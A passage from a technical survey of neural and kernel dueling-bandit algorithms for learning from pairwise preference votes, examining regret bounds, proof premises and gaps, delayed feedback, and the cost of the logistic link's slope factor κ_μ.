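| B | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
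| C | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

A has the highest output, so NDB-UCB picks it as the first arm. B differs from A only in the first feature, which past comparisons have covered well, while C differs from A only in the second. NDB-UCB therefore picks C as the second arm, although C has the lowest output.

The network predicts that A will win with probability μ(0.3), or 57%. Whichever one wins, the second entry of V rises from 4 to 4.36 and σ(C, A) falls from 0.424 to 0.406. The vote affects only the next retraining.

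NDB-TS would draw a number for B with mean −0.10 and standard deviation 0.19, and one for C with mean −0.30 and standard deviation 0.42. A's draw is always 0. The draws for B and C are both negative about 53% of the time, and then the algorithm pairs A with itself. NDB-UCB also pairs A with itself if ν is 0.5, since the totals for A, B and C become 0.50, 0.49 and 0.41.

### The theorems and their premises

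Theorem 1 bounds the error of the estimated reward differences. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every pair of drafts in every round,

|[f(x) − f(x′)] − [h(x; θ) − h(x′; θ)]| ≤ ν σ(x, x′) + 2ε,

where ε is the linearization error, of order m^(−1/6) (t/λ)^(4/3) up to logarithms and a factor for depth.

The guarantee can be very weak. In the example with κ_μ = 0.105, d̃ = 10, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the theoretical ν is about 29, so the error bar for the difference between drafts C and A is about 12. Rewards between −1 and 1 cannot differ by more than 2. The learner would need about 400 more duels between the two drafts to bring the error bar below 2, even if d̃ stayed the same.

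Theorem 2 bounds the average regret of NDB-UCB by

(3/2) (β + B√(λ/κ_μ) + 1) √(2c₀ T d̃) + 1,

which is of order (√d̃/κ_μ + B√(λ/κ_μ)) · √(T d̃). The constant c₀ is an upper bound on the squared length of the scaled gradient differences. Theorem 3 gives the same order for NDB-TS. On their conference slides, Verma and colleagues shorten both bounds to d̃√T, which hides κ_μ and B.

For d̃ = 50, λ = 1, B = 1, c₀ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 113,000. The regret cannot exceed 20,000, because each round adds at most 2. If d̃ stayed at 50, the bound would first drop below the trivial limit of 2 per round after about 320,000 rounds. Nearly all of the bound's size comes from the factor 1/κ_μ in β.

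The proof relies on nine premises:

| Premise | About | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Votes follow the BTL model with a known link function | the world | Noise in the votes averages to zero |
| Rewards lie between −1 and 1 | the world | κ_μ has a positive lower bound |
| The rewards satisfy the norm bound B | the world, as seen by the kernel | Weights near θ₀ can reproduce the rewards |
| No two inputs are parallel | the world | The kernel matrix is invertible |
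| All outputs are zero at θ₀ | the network | Every vote costs log 2 at the start |
| The width exceeds a large polynomial in T | the network | Linearization errors stay small |
| Training does not end with a higher loss than it started with | the optimizer | The weights stay near θ₀ |
| Training ends where the gradient of the loss is exactly zero | the optimizer | An equation replaces the ridge formula |
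| Fitted reward differences stay where the link's slope is at least κ_μ | the optimizer | Errors in vote probabilities limit errors in rewards |

Verma and colleagues do not list the last premise, but their proof uses it.

### From votes to an error bar

As with NeuralUCB, a wide enough network has weights θ* near θ₀ at which its linearization reproduces the true reward of every draft. With votes, the norm bound B can be smaller, because shifting all rewards for a question by a constant changes neither the votes nor the regret. The proof therefore works for any shifted version of f, and B only has to cover the version with the smallest norm. For the two drafts about bleach on wool, the norm was 1.03 when both rewards were 1. Shifting both rewards to 0 reduces it to 0. When the rewards are 1 and −1, no shift reduces the norm below 4.47.

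The trained weights must also stay near θ₀. At θ₀ each vote costs log 2, so the starting loss is at most t log 2 / m. If training ends with no more than that, the penalty alone cannot exceed it either, and therefore

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ √(2t log 2 / (mλ)).

This step requires little of the optimizer. But the permitted movement grows with the number of votes, and the strictest condition in the proof requires a network width that grows like T¹⁴.

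The next step is the main departure from NeuralUCB. Cross-entropy has no explicit solution like the ridge estimate, so Verma and colleagues use the condition that the gradient of the loss is zero at a minimum:

(1/m) Σ [μ(h(x_{s,1}; θ) − h(x_{s,2}; θ)) − y_s] · [g(x_{s,1}; θ) − g(x_{s,2}; θ)] + λ(θ − θ₀) = 0.

Each vote adds its gradient difference, multiplied by the error in the predicted probability, to the weight update. The penalty adds a term pointing back towards θ₀, and at the solution all these terms sum to zero.

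Verma and colleagues assume that training minimizes the loss exactly, but gradient descent does not guarantee this because the loss is not convex in the weights. The proof would also work at any point with zero gradient and a loss no higher than at θ₀. But a finite number of steps usually leaves some gradient r. Carrying r through the proof adds √m ‖r‖/√(κ_μ λ) to the factor in front of the error bar. With λ = 1, this term stays below 1 only if ‖r‖ is below 0.32/√m. If c₀ = 1, the gradient at θ₀ can be as large as t/(2√m), so after 1,000 votes training may have to shrink it by a factor of about 1,500.

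The balance equation contains the trained network's gradients and outputs, while V and θ* belong to the linearization at θ₀. The proof replaces the network's gradients and outputs with their linearized counterparts and bounds the error from each replacement. If the width conditions hold, these errors together contribute at most the "+1" in ν.

The equation now limits the errors in predicted vote probabilities, but the theorem concerns rewards. The mean-value theorem connects the two. If z is the fitted difference for a pair and z* the true one, then

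μ(z) − μ(z*) = μ′(c) (z − z*)

for some c between z and z*. If the slope μ′(c) is at least 0.105, an error of 0.01 in the vote probability means an error of at most 0.095 in the reward difference. Applying the same argument to all past votes together brings the factor 1/κ_μ into the bound.

This step has a gap. Verma and colleagues define κ_μ as the smallest slope over true reward differences, but c can lie anywhere between the true and the fitted difference. If the true difference is 2 and the fitted one is 5, the average slope between them is 0.038, about a third of κ_μ. The bound on weight movement does not rule out such values, since after 1,000 votes with λ = 1 and c₀ = 1 it allows fitted differences of up to 37 in the linearized network. Deb and colleagues avoid the problem for linear rewards by restricting the fitted weights to a ball and taking the smallest slope over every difference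 that weights in the ball can produce. The same restriction should work here, but κ_μ would then be smaller if the ball allowed differences above 2.

What remains is the noise. Let ε_s be the vote y_s minus its true probability. Whichever pair the learner chose, ε_s averages to zero and lies between −1 and 1. The bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore applies with Δg_s/√m in place of x_s:

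‖Σ ε_s Δg_s/√m‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ √(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)).

Dividing by κ_μ gives β. Verma and colleagues use a noise scale of 1, but ½ is enough for a variable with two outcomes one unit apart. Deb and colleagues use ½ in their linear proof, and using it here would halve β. If the votes do not follow the BTL model with this link function, ε_s has a nonzero mean for some pairs, and the errors accumulate instead of canceling.

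Putting the pieces together gives

√m ‖θ* − θ‖_V ≤ β + B√(λ/κ_μ) + 1,

and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns this into Theorem 1.

### From the error bar to regret

Let x* be the best draft in a round, and ignore linearization errors. By Theorem 1, x* is better than the first arm x₁ by at most h(x*; θ) − h(x₁; θ) + ν σ(x*, x₁). Because the second arm x₂ maximizes the optimistic value, replacing x* with x₂ can only increase this, so

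f(x*) − f(x₁) ≤ h(x₂; θ) − h(x₁; θ) + ν σ(x₂, x₁).

For the second arm, the proof takes a detour through the first:

f(x*) − f(x₂) = [f(x*) − f(x₁)] + [f(x₁) − f(x₂)].

The first bracket has the bound just derived. By Theorem 1, the second is at most h(x₁; θ) − h(x₂; θ) + ν σ(x₁, x₂). Adding the shortfalls of both arms gives twice the average regret r of the round:

2r ≤ h(x₂; θ) − h(x₁; θ) + 3ν σ(x₁, x₂).

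The greedy choice of x₁ makes the difference in outputs zero or negative, so r is at most 1.5 ν σ(x₁, x₂).

In the example, suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.40. The error bars with ν = 1 happen to contain all the true differences. Showing A and C gives a regret of 0.075, below the bound of 0.64.

When both arms are the same, σ is zero, so the inequality implies that the regret is also zero if the error bars are valid. NDB-UCB then pairs a draft with itself only if that draft is already the best. This guarantee no longer holds if the multiplier is too small. At ν = 0.5, the learner pairs A with itself although B is better. If the same three drafts were offered every round, the learner would never collect another informative vote and would lose 0.05 each time. Verma and colleagues leave such self-duels out of the training data. As Deb and colleagues note for the linear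 case, a self-duel adds only the constant log 2 to the loss, so leaving it out does not change the fitted weights.

The rest follows the linear case. The determinant identity bounds the sum of the squared bonuses by 2c₀(λ/κ_μ)d̃, and Cauchy-Schwarz then gives Theorem 2.

The NDB-TS proof adapts the saturated-arms argument of Neural Thompson Sampling and measures each arm's uncertainty relative to x₁. Its constants are much larger than those for NDB-UCB. For five arms and 10,000 rounds, carrying them through the proof gives a leading factor about 1,000 times as large.

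### Synthetic experiments

Verma and colleagues tested both algorithms on two artificial reward functions, 10(xᵀw)² and cos(3xᵀw). They drew each coordinate of the hidden vector w and of every arm's features uniformly between −1 and 1. The standard problem had d = 5 features and K = 5 arms, and they repeated each experiment 20 times. The network had two hidden layers of width 50 and was retrained every 20 rounds with 50 gradient steps. Unlike the algorithm in the theorems, the code used gradients at the current weights and ordinary weight decay.

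Verma and colleagues compared NDB-UCB and NDB-TS with LinDB-UCB, LinDB-TS and CoLSTIM, which use linear reward models. They tuned ν for LinDB-UCB and LinDB-TS, found that ν = 1 worked best on the square reward, and used that value for the neural algorithms without further tuning. Both neural algorithms had lower average and weak regret than all three linear ones, including when the researchers rescaled the square reward and used other cosine rewards.

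The linear learners were likely to do poorly. Both rewards have the same value at x and −x, and the features are symmetric around zero, so the best linear fit to either reward on randomly chosen arms is flat. The experiments show that the network learned some of the curvature from votes. They didn't include a quadratic or kernel model, so we can't tell whether the network learned better than one of those would have.

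The square reward also violates the theorem's assumption that rewards lie between −1 and 1. Its average is about 5.6 in five dimensions, and many votes are close to certain.

Regret rose when Verma and colleagues increased K or d from 5 to 25. This agrees with the theory, since d̃ tends to grow with both, but it is weak evidence because regret could also rise for other reasons. The average square reward grows in proportion to d, reaching about 28 at d = 25, so the same relative mistake adds more regret. With more arms, the best arm also tends to be further above the average, which would raise the regret of a learner that chose at random.

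### Changes to individual steps

The same proof covers a learner that shows one draft and asks for a yes or no, where the probability of a yes is μ(f(x)). The only change is that single gradients replace gradient differences. The error bar then applies to the reward itself, not just to reward differences, because the level of f can be estimated from the share of yes answers.

For this yes-or-no problem, Bae and Lee (2025), in *Neural Logistic Bandits*, replaced the noise bound with an inequality that weights each observation by its variance, which is small when the probability of the vote is near 0 or 1. The earlier bound assumed the worst slope throughout. The change improves the order of the regret from d̃√T/κ_μ to d̃√(T/κ_μ). They also define the smallest slope over the possible fitted weights as well as the arms, and compute the multiplier from arms already shown, so it does not depend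 on future drafts. Their algorithm trains for a fixed number of gradient steps, which the theorem sets instead of assuming that training reaches an exact minimum.

*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) applies two of these ideas to pairwise votes by accounting for the variance of each vote and computing the bonus from last-layer features. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) change the goal to bounding the largest shortfall of the learner's final policy. This suits a developer who pays for comparisons and cares little about which drafts the annotators see.

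### Delayed votes

Users may answer a comparison much later or not at all. In *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that each vote arrives within a window of M rounds with known probability ρ, and that the learner discards later votes. Their algorithm, NDB-DF, chooses arms as NDB-UCB does but replaces y_s in the loss with y_s/ρ if the vote has arrived and with 0 if it has not.

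Suppose the learner shows 100 pairs in which the first draft wins with probability 0.6, and ρ is 0.8. On average, 48 of the 60 wins arrive. Each counts as 1.25, for a total of 60, so the weighted total is correct on average. A missing vote counts as 0, the same as a vote for the second draft.

The balance equation keeps its form with the new values in place of y_s, and the proof splits its error into three parts. The noise term grows by a factor of 1/ρ. A second term covers the most recent M rounds, whose votes may still arrive. The third contains the linearization errors, as before. Wang and colleagues obtain regret of order

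(√d̃/(ρκ_μ) + B√(λ/κ_μ) + M/(ρκ_μ m)) · √(T d̃).

The factor 1/m in this formula, which makes the effect of delay negligible for a wide network, appears to be a mistake. Each pending vote adds a gradient difference whose length grows like √m to the sum, and the proof multiplies the sum by another √m, so the two cancel the 1/m. The corrected delay term does not shrink with width, and equals M/(ρ√(κ_μ λ)) if c₀ = 1. For M = 10, ρ = 0.8, d̃ = 50, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 39, compared with 89 for the noise term.

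Wang and colleagues also simplify the bound to M d̃√T/(ρκ_μ), which multiplies the noise term by M instead of adding a separate term for delay. This simplified form is a poor guide to how long to wait. If a pending vote has a 20% chance of arriving in each round, M/ρ is smallest for a window of one round, which discards 80% of the votes. With the corrected sum and the constants above, the best window is about ten rounds.

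The bound on weight movement also needs repair, because it assumes that the cross-entropy part of the loss is never negative. With ρ = 0.8, a win that has arrived contributes −1.25 log μ(z) + 0.25 log μ(−z), where z is the fitted difference, and this falls without limit as z grows. The quadratic penalty should still keep the weights within a distance of order 1/√m, but the permitted movement would grow like t instead of √t, so the network would have to be even wider.

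It is also unclear why the weights are necessary. The proof assumes that whether a vote arrives does not depend on which draft won. Under that assumption, the arrived votes are a random sample of all votes, so a learner can train on them alone without bias. Weighting also adds noise. In the example with 100 pairs, it makes the variance of the estimated 60% win rate 30% higher than using the arrived votes alone.

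In the experiments, NDB-DF nevertheless had lower regret than both a version that ignored missing votes and one that filled them in with the network's own predictions. Wang and colleagues used quadratic and cubic rewards with 20 arms and 20 features, and also 29 prompt-selection tasks. If votes arrive independently of their outcome, unbiasedness cannot explain the advantage over the version that ignored missing votes. NDB-DF may do better because it treats every pending duel as a provisional win for the second arm, which the learner chose in order to explore. That would temporarily raise the estimates of less familiar arms and make the learner explore more. Comparing the algorithms with the multiplier ν tuned separately for each could test this.

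## The cost of learning from binary comparisons

The factor 1/κ_μ accounts for nearly all of the size of the NDB-UCB regret bound, where κ_μ is the sigmoid's smallest slope over the possible reward differences. (Many papers write κ for the reciprocal, 1/κ_μ.) The factor appears because the learner sees which of two options was preferred instead of a score for each. Later proofs remove most of it, but mainly for kernel methods and not for trained networks.

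### The size of the factor

If rewards lie between −S and S, they can differ by up to 2S, and the sigmoid is flattest there. Its slope is μ(z)(1 − μ(z)), so

1/κ_μ = e^(2S) + 2 + e^(−2S).

This factor is about 9.5 for S = 1, 57 for S = 2 and 22,000 for S = 5. Verma and colleagues assume that S = 1 without loss of generality, but rescaling the rewards doesn't make the problem easier. Dividing rewards between −5 and 5 by 5 changes the link function to μ(5z), which lowers the factor to about 4,400. Converting the regret back to the original units multiplies it by 5, which cancels the reduction.

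With d̃ = 50 and the other constants as before, the bound for S = 5 first drops below the trivial limit after about 61 billion rounds, compared with 320,000 for S = 1.

A single bad draft can make the factor this large, because the definition of κ_μ covers every pair of drafts, including drafts the learner never shows and pairs that answer different questions. If one draft has a reward of −9 and the rest range from −1 to 1, the largest difference is 10 and the factor is again about 22,000.

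In the experiments of Verma and colleagues, the cosine reward stays between −1 and 1, but the square reward, 10(xᵀw)², goes far beyond the assumed range. It approaches 250 when every coordinate of x and w is close to 1. For a more typical hidden vector, with coordinates of average size ½, its maximum is 62.5 and 1/κ_μ is about 10²⁷. The theorem's multiplier ν would then exceed 10¹³, and NDB-UCB would choose its second arm by uncertainty alone for any feasible number of rounds. The experiments used ν = 1, so the theorem does not explain their low regret on the square reward.

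### Why near-ties are the most informative votes

If one draft beats another with probability p, the variance of the vote and the slope of the sigmoid at that point are both p(1 − p). Votes between nearly equal drafts are therefore the noisiest, but their probabilities also respond most to a change in reward.

If one item beats another with probability p, the standard error of the estimated win probability after n votes on the pair is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest for a tie. Dividing by the slope of the logistic function, p(1 − p), gives the standard error of the reward difference, 1/√(n p(1 − p)). This is smallest for a tie because the slope has a larger effect than the noise in the votes.

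| Reward difference | Probability of winning | Slope and variance | Votes for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2,200,000 |

The proof of Theorem 1 combines the high noise of a near-tie with the small slope of a near-certain vote, although no vote has both. Even if every past vote were between drafts whose rewards differ by 10, the standard error would be only √22,000/√n, or about 148/√n, whereas the proof has 22,000 in place of 148. Weighting each vote by its own variance can therefore reduce 1/κ_μ to 1/√κ_μ.

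A larger reduction is possible because a learner with low regret mostly shows pairs of good drafts. These pairs are near-ties, for which the factor 1/√(slope) is only about 2.

### Weighting votes by their variance

For yes-or-no feedback on single drafts, Bae and Lee put this weighting into the exploration bonus. In place of V, their second algorithm, NeuralLog-UCB-2, keeps the matrix

W = λI + (1/m) Σ μ′(h(x_s; θ_s)) g(x_s; θ₀) g(x_s; θ₀)ᵀ.

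A draft adds a quarter of its outer product if the network predicts a yes with 50% probability, and about a hundredth if the network predicts a yes with 99% probability.

The proof needs a bound on the accumulated noise that uses these variances. Faury and colleagues proved one for linear rewards in 2020, but it contains the term d log 2, where d is the number of features. For tangent features, d is the number of weights, so this term is about 5,200 for a network with 7,460 weights. Bae and Lee instead track the length of the noise vector from round to round and apply Freedman's inequality, a bound for sums of dependent noise terms that tightens when the variance is small. Their bound has a log-determinant in place of the number of weights.

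The new inequality has larger constants. For duels over 10,000 rounds, with both log-determinants equal to 50, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and scaled gradient differences of length at most 1, it bounds the noise by about 361. The old inequality gives about 23 for S = 1 and 1,110 for S = 5, so in this example the new one is tighter only when S is above roughly 3.9.

NeuralLog-UCB-2 has regret of order

B² d̃ √(s*T) + B⁴ d̃²/κ_μ,

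up to logarithms and terms with lower powers of d̃, where s* is the average slope at the best arms. A flat slope reduces the leading term because Bae and Lee measure regret in probabilities of a yes. If the best answers get a yes 99% of the time, even a noticeably lower reward costs little probability.

The second term still depends on the worst slope because training puts no hard limit on the weights. The proof allows for on the order of d̃²/κ_μ rounds in which the fitted weights are too far from θ₀ for the sharper argument to apply. This term can be enormous, since κ_μ here is the smallest slope over every output that weights within the norm bound could produce. For the two drafts about bleach on wool, with rewards of 1 and −1, B is 6.3. If the scaled tangent features have length 1, outputs can reach 6.3 and 1/κ_μ is about 560, whereas the true rewards alone would give 5.1. With d̃ = 50,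 the second term is about 2 billion, while regret in probabilities cannot exceed 1 per round.

NeuralLog-UCB-2 had the lowest regret in experiments with three synthetic rewards and three classification datasets. One synthetic reward, 20 cos(xᵀθ), can reach 20, where the reciprocal of the logistic function's slope is about 485 million. Bae and Lee ran the algorithms with this reciprocal set to 10, tuned the size of the bonus by grid search, and kept only the diagonals of the matrices. The results suggest that weighting by variance works well in practice, but they don't test the predicted dependence on κ_μ.

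Bae and Lee remark that their analysis can improve Verma and colleagues' rate for duels to d̃√(T/κ_μ). They do not claim that the stronger rate of NeuralLog-UCB-2 extends to duels.

### Kernel methods and the elimination of poor arms

Kernel methods avoid the difficulties of training a network because their logistic loss has a single minimum. Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, studied duels over infinitely many arms with a reward from a known RKHS. They defined a kernel for pairs,

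k(x₁, x₂) + k(x₁′, x₂′) − k(x₁, x₂′) − k(x₁′, x₂),

which is the inner product of two feature differences. The pair of drafts about bleach has a value of 1 + 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.2 with itself, and a pair of unrelated drafts has a value of 2. Switching to pairs leaves the norm of the reward unchanged and only doubles the kernel's eigenvalues.

MaxMinLCB chooses the two arms through a game. It picks one arm to maximize a lower confidence bound on its probability of winning, and the other to minimize that bound. Its regret is of order γ_T√T/κ_μ², where γ_T is the maximum information gain. For S = 5, 1/κ_μ² is about 485 million.

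*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) reduced the order of the regret bound to √(γ_T T), with no κ_μ. Its algorithm, MR-LPF, works in phases, which for a total of 10,000 votes have 100, 1,000, 3,163, 5,625 and 112 votes. Within a phase, the learner repeatedly shows the pair of surviving arms whose difference is most uncertain. At the end of the phase, it fits a model to the votes and drops every arm that is unlikely to be the best, which is any arm with less than a 50% chance of beating some other survivor even by an optimistic estimate.

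This design improves the bound in two ways. First, the uncertainty depends on which pairs the learner has shown but not on which option won, so the choice of pairs within a phase is independent of the votes in that phase. This allows simpler confidence intervals, without the extra factor of √γ_T that adaptive choices require. Second, elimination removes lopsided comparisons. If the first phase is long enough, every survivor beats every other with probability between 25% and 75%. The slope is then at least 3/16, so Kayal and colleagues can replace 1/κ_μ with 6 from the second phase onwards.

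The final bound contains no κ_μ, but the theorem holds only when T exceeds a threshold that grows roughly like 1/κ_μ⁴, because the first phase lasts only √T votes and has to use the original κ_μ. For 275 arms, λ = B = 1, δ = 0.05 and an information gain of 5, the threshold is about 3 billion votes for S = 1 and 5 × 10²² for S = 5, both unrealistically large.

Kayal and colleagues measure regret by the probability that the best arm would beat the arms shown. Measuring it in rewards instead would not add another exponential factor. For S = 5, regret in rewards is between 4 and 20 times regret in probabilities.

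MR-LPF had lower regret than MaxMinLCB on every synthetic function tested and on restaurant recommendations built from 2,563 Yelp reviews. MR-LPF's regret stayed high during the early phases and fell sharply after each elimination. The method would be hard to use in a chat assistant, because the assistant cannot carry a set of surviving answers from one question to the next.

Metelli, Drago and Mussi (2025), in *Generalized Kernelized Bandits*, also used Freedman's inequality and obtained a bound of order γ_T√(T/κ*) for feedback on single arms, where κ* describes the nonlinearity of the link. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026), which studies votes between whole sequences of actions, still multiplies its confidence bound by the worst-case factor 1/κ_μ, although its proof suggests a sharper version.

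### Choosing both arms together

Ben Yahmed and colleagues obtained a bound without phases and for general classes of reward functions. Their algorithm, GINOP, keeps every function in the class whose log-loss on the past votes is close to the best achievable. For each pair of arms, it computes ω(x, x′), the largest disagreement among these functions about the reward difference. It then shows the pair that maximizes

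f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′),

where f̂ is the function with the lowest loss. In the earlier example with drafts A, B and C, using σ in place of ω gives 1.09 for A and B, 1.12 for A and C, and 1.07 for B and C. Pairing A with itself gives 1.00. GINOP would therefore show A and C, as NDB-UCB did.

The proof shows that the regret of a round is at most ω for the chosen pair. It then uses the fact that lopsided comparisons are expensive. If the rewards of two drafts differ by 5, the worse draft is at least 5 below the best, so the average regret of the round is at least 2.5. In general, the slope at the chosen pair is at least ¼ minus half the regret of the round. A learner can spend many rounds on the flat part of the sigmoid only if it has high regret. This leads to an inequality of the form

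R ≤ a + b√R,

which implies R ≤ 2a + b². The term a grows like √T and depends on the slope at the best pair. Since that pair consists of the best arm and itself, the slope is always ¼. Only b² contains 1/κ_μ.

The resulting bound is of order

√(T · d_σ · log N / μ′(0)) + d_σ² log N / κ_μ.

Here N is the number of functions needed to approximate the class closely. The quantity d_σ is a version of the *eluder dimension*, the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which, for each comparison, some function in the class agrees well with the truth on all earlier ones but is clearly wrong on that one. Ben Yahmed and colleagues weight the error by the slope at the true difference, which keeps κ_μ out of the dimension itself.

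For linear rewards with d features, the bound becomes 2d√T + d³/κ_μ, ignoring logarithms and constants. With d = 10 and S = 5, the second term is 22 million and exceeds the first until about 1.2 trillion rounds. The new bound is still a large improvement on the older one, which is of order d√T/κ_μ, because it falls below the trivial limit after about 2.2 million rounds instead of 485 million.

For kernels, the bound is 2γ_T√T + γ_T³/κ_μ. The second term is of lower order only if γ_T grows more slowly than T^(1/4), which requires a smooth kernel. Kayal and colleagues note that γ_T for neural tangent kernels may grow faster than √T, in which case both terms eventually exceed T.

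GINOP also had lower regret than NDB-UCB and NDB-TS on a cosine reward over 2,000 rounds. Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute this to the dependence on κ_μ, but the experiment is weak evidence for that explanation. The reward lies between −1 and 1, so 1/κ_μ is at most 9.5, and both neural algorithms used ν = 1 instead of the theoretical multiplier. The description of the experiment also omits the class of functions GINOP searched. If that class contained only cosines, GINOP had a large advantage.

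### Which results cover trained networks

| Algorithm | Reward model | Feedback | Leading term | Where κ_μ remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDB-UCB | trained wide network | duels | d̃√T/κ_μ | leading term |
| NeuralLog-UCB-1 | trained wide network | yes or no (duels in a remark) | d̃√(T/κ_μ) | leading term |
| NeuralLog-UCB-2 | trained wide network | yes or no | d̃√(s*T) | added term |
| MaxMinLCB | kernel | duels | γ_T√T/κ_μ² | leading term |
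| MR-LPF | kernel | duels | √(γ_T T) | minimum number of votes |
| GINOP | general class | duels | √(T d_σ log N) | added term |

None of these results combines duels, a trained network and a leading term without κ_μ. The theorem for GINOP formally allows a class of networks, but Ben Yahmed and colleagues bound d_σ only for linear and kernel rewards. GINOP also needs the exact best fit and a search over every function that fits nearly as well, and gradient descent provides neither. A proof for wide networks seems feasible, since GINOP's argument treats each round separately and the noise inequality of Bae and Lee applies to tangent features. Such a proof would still need the large width and accurate training that the existing neural theorems assume.

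### Whether a vote is worth a rating

Kayal and colleagues conclude that a learner needs no more votes than numerical scores to identify an arm close to the best. Ben Yahmed and colleagues similarly describe votes as statistically as efficient as direct rewards. Both claims mean that regret grows with the same powers of T and of the class's complexity, ignoring constant factors. Kayal and colleagues also call their comparison with the best possible rate informal, because the known lower bound assumes Gaussian noise.

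The constants depend on how noisy the ratings would be. A BTL vote is equivalent to giving each draft a score with Gumbel noise and reporting only which score is higher. Near a tie, a learner needs about twice as many votes as pairs of such scores to estimate the reward difference equally well. The claim is therefore reasonable if the people giving ratings are about as inconsistent as the voters. If each score has noise of only 0.1, as an automatic test might, one pair of scores is about as informative as 200 votes.

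Estimating a reward difference can take far fewer duels than yes-or-no ratings. If two answers each get a yes 99% of the time, estimating their reward difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 duels or about 40,000 yes-or-no ratings.

All of this assumes the BTL model is correct and the true reward belongs to the class. Suppose users click at random 10% of the time, and A's true reward is 3 higher than B's, which is 3 higher than C's. A sigmoid fitted to each pair separately would give differences of 2.28 for A and B, 2.28 for B and C, and 2.90 for A and C. No reward function has these differences, so the fitted rewards depend on which pairs the learner happens to show. For A and C, the true rewards have a log-loss about 0.11 per vote higher than the best fit. With enough such votes, GINOP would discard the true reward function. Random clicks affect near-ties less, because they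 shrink small differences by about 10% without changing their order.

Disagreement among users is harder to handle. Suppose a third of them rank three drafts A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. The BTL model's best fit to these votes gives all three drafts the same reward. If some users care much more about the choice than others, average numerical ratings could still show that one draft is better overall.

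## Effective dimension and when the regret bound is sublinear

Apart from κ_μ, the neural regret bounds depend mainly on the effective dimension d̃. It grows with the number of rounds T, because each new question brings drafts that the learner has never seen, although earlier examples held it at 50. If d̃ grows as fast as √T, a bound of order d̃√T grows as fast as T and no longer guarantees sublinear regret.

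### The competing definitions

Zhou and colleagues normalize the log-determinant over all TK drafts, while Verma and colleagues use all pairs of drafts within each round. *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (Kassraie and Krause, 2022) uses the maximum information gain γ_T, which is computed for the worst possible T inputs and so doesn't depend on the data. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (Salgia, Vakili and Zhao, 2022) compares the information gain with a fourth version, which is a trace. The table applies each definition to a single round with the two drafts about bleach on wool, using a kernel value of 0.9, λ = 1 and κ_μ = 0.105.

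| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | log det(I + H/λ) | 1.16 |
| Normalized version | log det(I + H/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ) | 1.06 |
| Pairwise version | log det(I + κ_μH′/λ) | 0.02 |
| Information gain γ₂ | ½ max log det(I + H/λ) over any two inputs | 0.69 |
| Trace version | tr(H(H + λI)⁻¹) | 0.75 |

Dividing the log-determinant by log(1 + TK/λ) makes a large difference over many rounds. With five drafts per round, 10,000 rounds and λ = 1, the divisor is 10.8, so a log-determinant of 50 becomes 4.6. If the noise variance in γ equals λ, the log-determinant over all TK drafts is at most 2γ_{TK}.

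An eigenvalue e of H adds log(1 + e/λ) to the log-determinant and e/(e + λ) to the trace. With λ = 1, a well-explored direction with e = 1,000 adds 6.9 to the log-determinant and 0.999 to the trace, while a direction with e = 0.01 adds about 0.01 to both. The trace is therefore closer to a literal count of directions, but the two differ by at most a logarithmic factor, so converting between them cannot turn fast growth into slow growth.

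### Does pairing the arms make d̃ larger?

Verma and colleagues expect their d̃ to be larger than the one for numerical rewards, because H′ sums over far more vectors than H does. They attribute the weaker regret bound to this. But the differences between K drafts are all combinations of the same K gradients. Writing g_i for the scaled gradient of draft i and summing over unordered pairs,

Σ (g_i − g_j)(g_i − g_j)ᵀ = K Σ g_i g_iᵀ − (Σ g_i)(Σ g_i)ᵀ.

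The right-hand side is at most K times the matrix for single drafts, and the definition multiplies it by κ_μ. So if Kκ_μ is at most 1, the pairwise d̃ cannot exceed the ordinary one. For rewards between −1 and 1, this condition holds for up to nine drafts per round. With more drafts, the pairwise d̃ is at most Kκ_μ times the ordinary one.

| Drafts in one round | Single drafts | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
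| 5 similar (kernel 0.9) | 2.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 unrelated (kernel 0) | 3.47 | 1.69 |
| 50 similar | 8.50 | 20.7 |
| 50 unrelated | 34.7 | 89.8 |

So the claim holds for 50 drafts but not for five. However, the multiplier κ_μ that shrinks d̃ also appears as 1/κ_μ elsewhere in the bound, so the small values for five drafts come with a larger factor there.

The growth with K comes from including pairs that the learner never shows. The proof needs only the log-determinant of the T pairs shown. For any two vectors, (a − b)(a − b)ᵀ is at most 2aaᵀ + 2bbᵀ, and the sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so the factor 2κ_μ is at most ½. The log-determinant for T votes is therefore no larger than the one for separate ratings of the 2T drafts shown, which is at most 2γ_{2T}. Pairing adds almost nothing to the regret bound, which is larger for votes than for ratings because of the link function.

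### The threshold at √T

If the effective dimension d̃ grows like T^a, a regret bound of order d̃√T grows like T^(a + ½), which is sublinear only if a is below ½. Verma and colleagues state this condition and compare it with an eigenvalue assumption in earlier work on linear dueling bandits.

The condition on d̃ is demanding even at a fixed T. With the constants of the earlier NDB-UCB example (λ = B = c₀ = 1, δ = 0.05 and rewards between −1 and 1), d̃ must be at most about 6 after 10,000 rounds, or about 92 after a million, for the bound to be below the trivial limit of 2 per round.

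### How fast γ_T grows for ReLU networks

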